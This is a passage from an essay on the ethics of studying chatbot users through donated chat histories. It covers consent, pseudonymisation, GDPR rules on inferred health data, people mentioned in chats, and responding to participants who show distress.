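Outside researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users to export and share their own chat logs, a method called data donation. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to obtain their chat histories, then gave explicit consent to share them. ChatGPT exports have in the past included a file of the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With this file, a researcher could ask the user months later how the rated advice turned out.

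Most people don't donate their chat histories when asked. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of the 2,884 participants (27%) in a winter 2026 study completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), and 21% donated their logs, even though users could review them and redact anything sensitive first. About half of the participants in the trial of giving up AI shared their ChatGPT records, but they had already agreed to let the researchers monitor their use.

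The 52 donors in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) received a different incentive, an analysis of their own habits, including how often they used AI for personal questions and how this had changed. This may attract people who wouldn't donate for money, but it will also attract people who already wonder whether they rely on AI too much.

What researchers can do with donated chats later depends on which identifiers they keep. The 36 undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) each received $10 for their full chat history. The researchers stored each student's chats together under an arbitrary number but kept no record of which number belonged to which student. They therefore can't ask a student follow-up questions, but they can match a regret in one chat to advice in an earlier one, which Anthropic's arrangement doesn't allow.

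Cutting the link between donors and their histories can also take away some of the donors' control. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told donors that a history couldn't be deleted on request afterwards, because the study kept no record of whose it was.

| What the researchers keep | Compare a person's chats over time | Ask about outcomes later | Find a person's data to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
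| Single conversations without an identifier | No | No | No |
| Whole histories under a code, with no list of people | Yes | No | No |
| Whole histories under a code, with a separate list of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third arrangement raises the question of which records people have agreed to let researchers link. In summer 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions* went back to the 767 donors and asked for their Prolific work records, to find out how often they used AI on the paid research tasks they did there. The consent form mentioned a coded identifier that might connect responses to "prior research records", but didn't name the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this.

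Naming the link would probably have put off the people who had used ChatGPT for paid work, which is a sensible reason for being vague. But those people also had the most to lose from the link, and some might not have realised what the phrase covered. The researchers could have explained the link after the upload and let people withdraw before making it.

### Asking for one event at a time

Donors usually hand over all their data at once, before anyone knows which parts will matter. The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead keeps a list of the sites the user visits, with page titles and times, on the user's computer. When it prompts the user for a second rating, it also requests permission to share only the relevant browsing since the chat, and shows the period this covers. The user can refuse each request, pause collection, or exclude particular websites.

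The design follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. A patient who describes a rash to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Someone who asks a chatbot about hotels might be willing to share the booking sites they visited that evening, but not a month of browsing.

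Most of the eight participants were comfortable with the arrangement, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. The extension may be less private than it sounds, because the text of chats and emails probably went to a server the researchers controlled. A language model has to sort that text by topic, and they used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which most laptops can't run. They describe the model as local but also as part of the backend.

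### Health, and people who never agreed

The GDPR prohibits the use of health information without a specific justification, such as explicit consent or a law that allows research with safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can be sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. A chat can therefore count as sensitive without mentioning a diagnosis. For example, someone who asks which foods to avoid while taking lithium has probably revealed that they have a psychiatric condition. A classifier's label that marks a user as depressed could also be sensitive.

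Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt data from privacy law for anyone who holds the list matching codes to names. If a project is likely to put people at high risk, its organisers must also assess that risk before they start. *MEM-STRESS* included such an assessment because it combined conversations about stress with sleep and heart-rate data from a ring. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used chats obtained through a company that pays people to contribute them, and only authorised team members could see those about health or money. Protection is less consistent in American law, where the main federal health-privacy rules cover doctors and insurers but generally not a chatbot company whose users tell it about an illness.

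Users can't consent on behalf of the people they write about. Suppose a user donates a conversation in which they mentioned that their partner takes antidepressants. European law doesn't regulate what the user types for purely personal reasons, but it does regulate a researcher who receives the conversation. The user's consent doesn't cover the partner's health information, so the researcher needs another legal justification for using it.

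Researchers normally have to inform people whose data they got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Informing them could also do harm. If a user had asked the chatbot how to leave a violent partner, a letter from a university to that partner would put the user in danger.

Removing the partner from the data is safer but difficult. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a program deleted names and contact details in the donor's browser before the upload. The researchers acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes references to life events, workplaces and other people. They plan to give other academics only partial access, under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone.

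Consent and privacy are harder to manage when researchers follow up on relationship advice, because the outcome also involves the user's partner. If a chatbot wrote a message for the user to send to the partner, the best evidence of whether it helped might be the partner's own opinion. To get it, the researchers would need the partner's consent and would have to reveal that a chatbot wrote the message.

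### When a follow-up shows distress

A participant's final questionnaire may show severe depression, or a donated chat may mention a plan for suicide. Researchers who ask for such information have some responsibility for what they learn. At the least, they should tell participants in advance whether anyone will read their answers and how soon, so that nobody mistakes a questionnaire for a way to call for help. They also need to decide beforehand what would make them act, and have someone qualified to respond.

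The *MEM-STRESS* researchers turned away applicants who reported a mental-health diagnosis or substantial distress, and directed them to support. They monitored conversations and ratings during the study so they could follow up on signs of acute distress. If a participant mentioned self-harm, the chatbot had instructions to stop its usual coaching and encourage them to contact emergency services, a crisis line or someone they trusted. *IMBUE* (2024), in which people practised difficult conversations with a simulated partner, gave participants two crisis lines in case the practice upset them. Providing crisis lines takes much less work than monitoring, but people in distress may not use them.

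Excluding distressed people protects them from the experiment, but researchers then learn little about the people they have most reason to worry about.

Large studies of ordinary use can't offer this kind of protection without giving up some privacy. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly 5,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed, or about one in 300, but they studied summaries of groups, which don't identify anyone to contact. The Ash study's ethics board exempted it under an American rule for records that researchers can't trace to individuals. That rule also legally requires researchers not to contact the people concerned, though the company could still respond through the app.

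Even with permission to contact people, a company would contact many of them by mistake. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of severely vulnerable users' conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 out of 30,000 conversations came from severely vulnerable users, it would flag 90 of those and 299 others. More than three-quarters of the resulting messages would go to people who weren't severely vulnerable, and who might mainly learn that someone was monitoring their chats. Showing a crisis number within the conversation would be less intrusive than an email from a researcher.

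A follow-up can also identify many people who need attention for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the UK advice trial, roughly 130 to 175 people had worse depression or anxiety scores by the follow-up. The advice probably didn't cause most of these declines, but anyone in serious difficulty needs help regardless of the cause.

Helping participants may change the outcome researchers are trying to measure. Researchers can account for this by recording the score that prompted the help as the participant's result. If they used only final scores, the users of a chatbot that harmed more people might score no worse than other participants, because more of them would have been referred to a counsellor.
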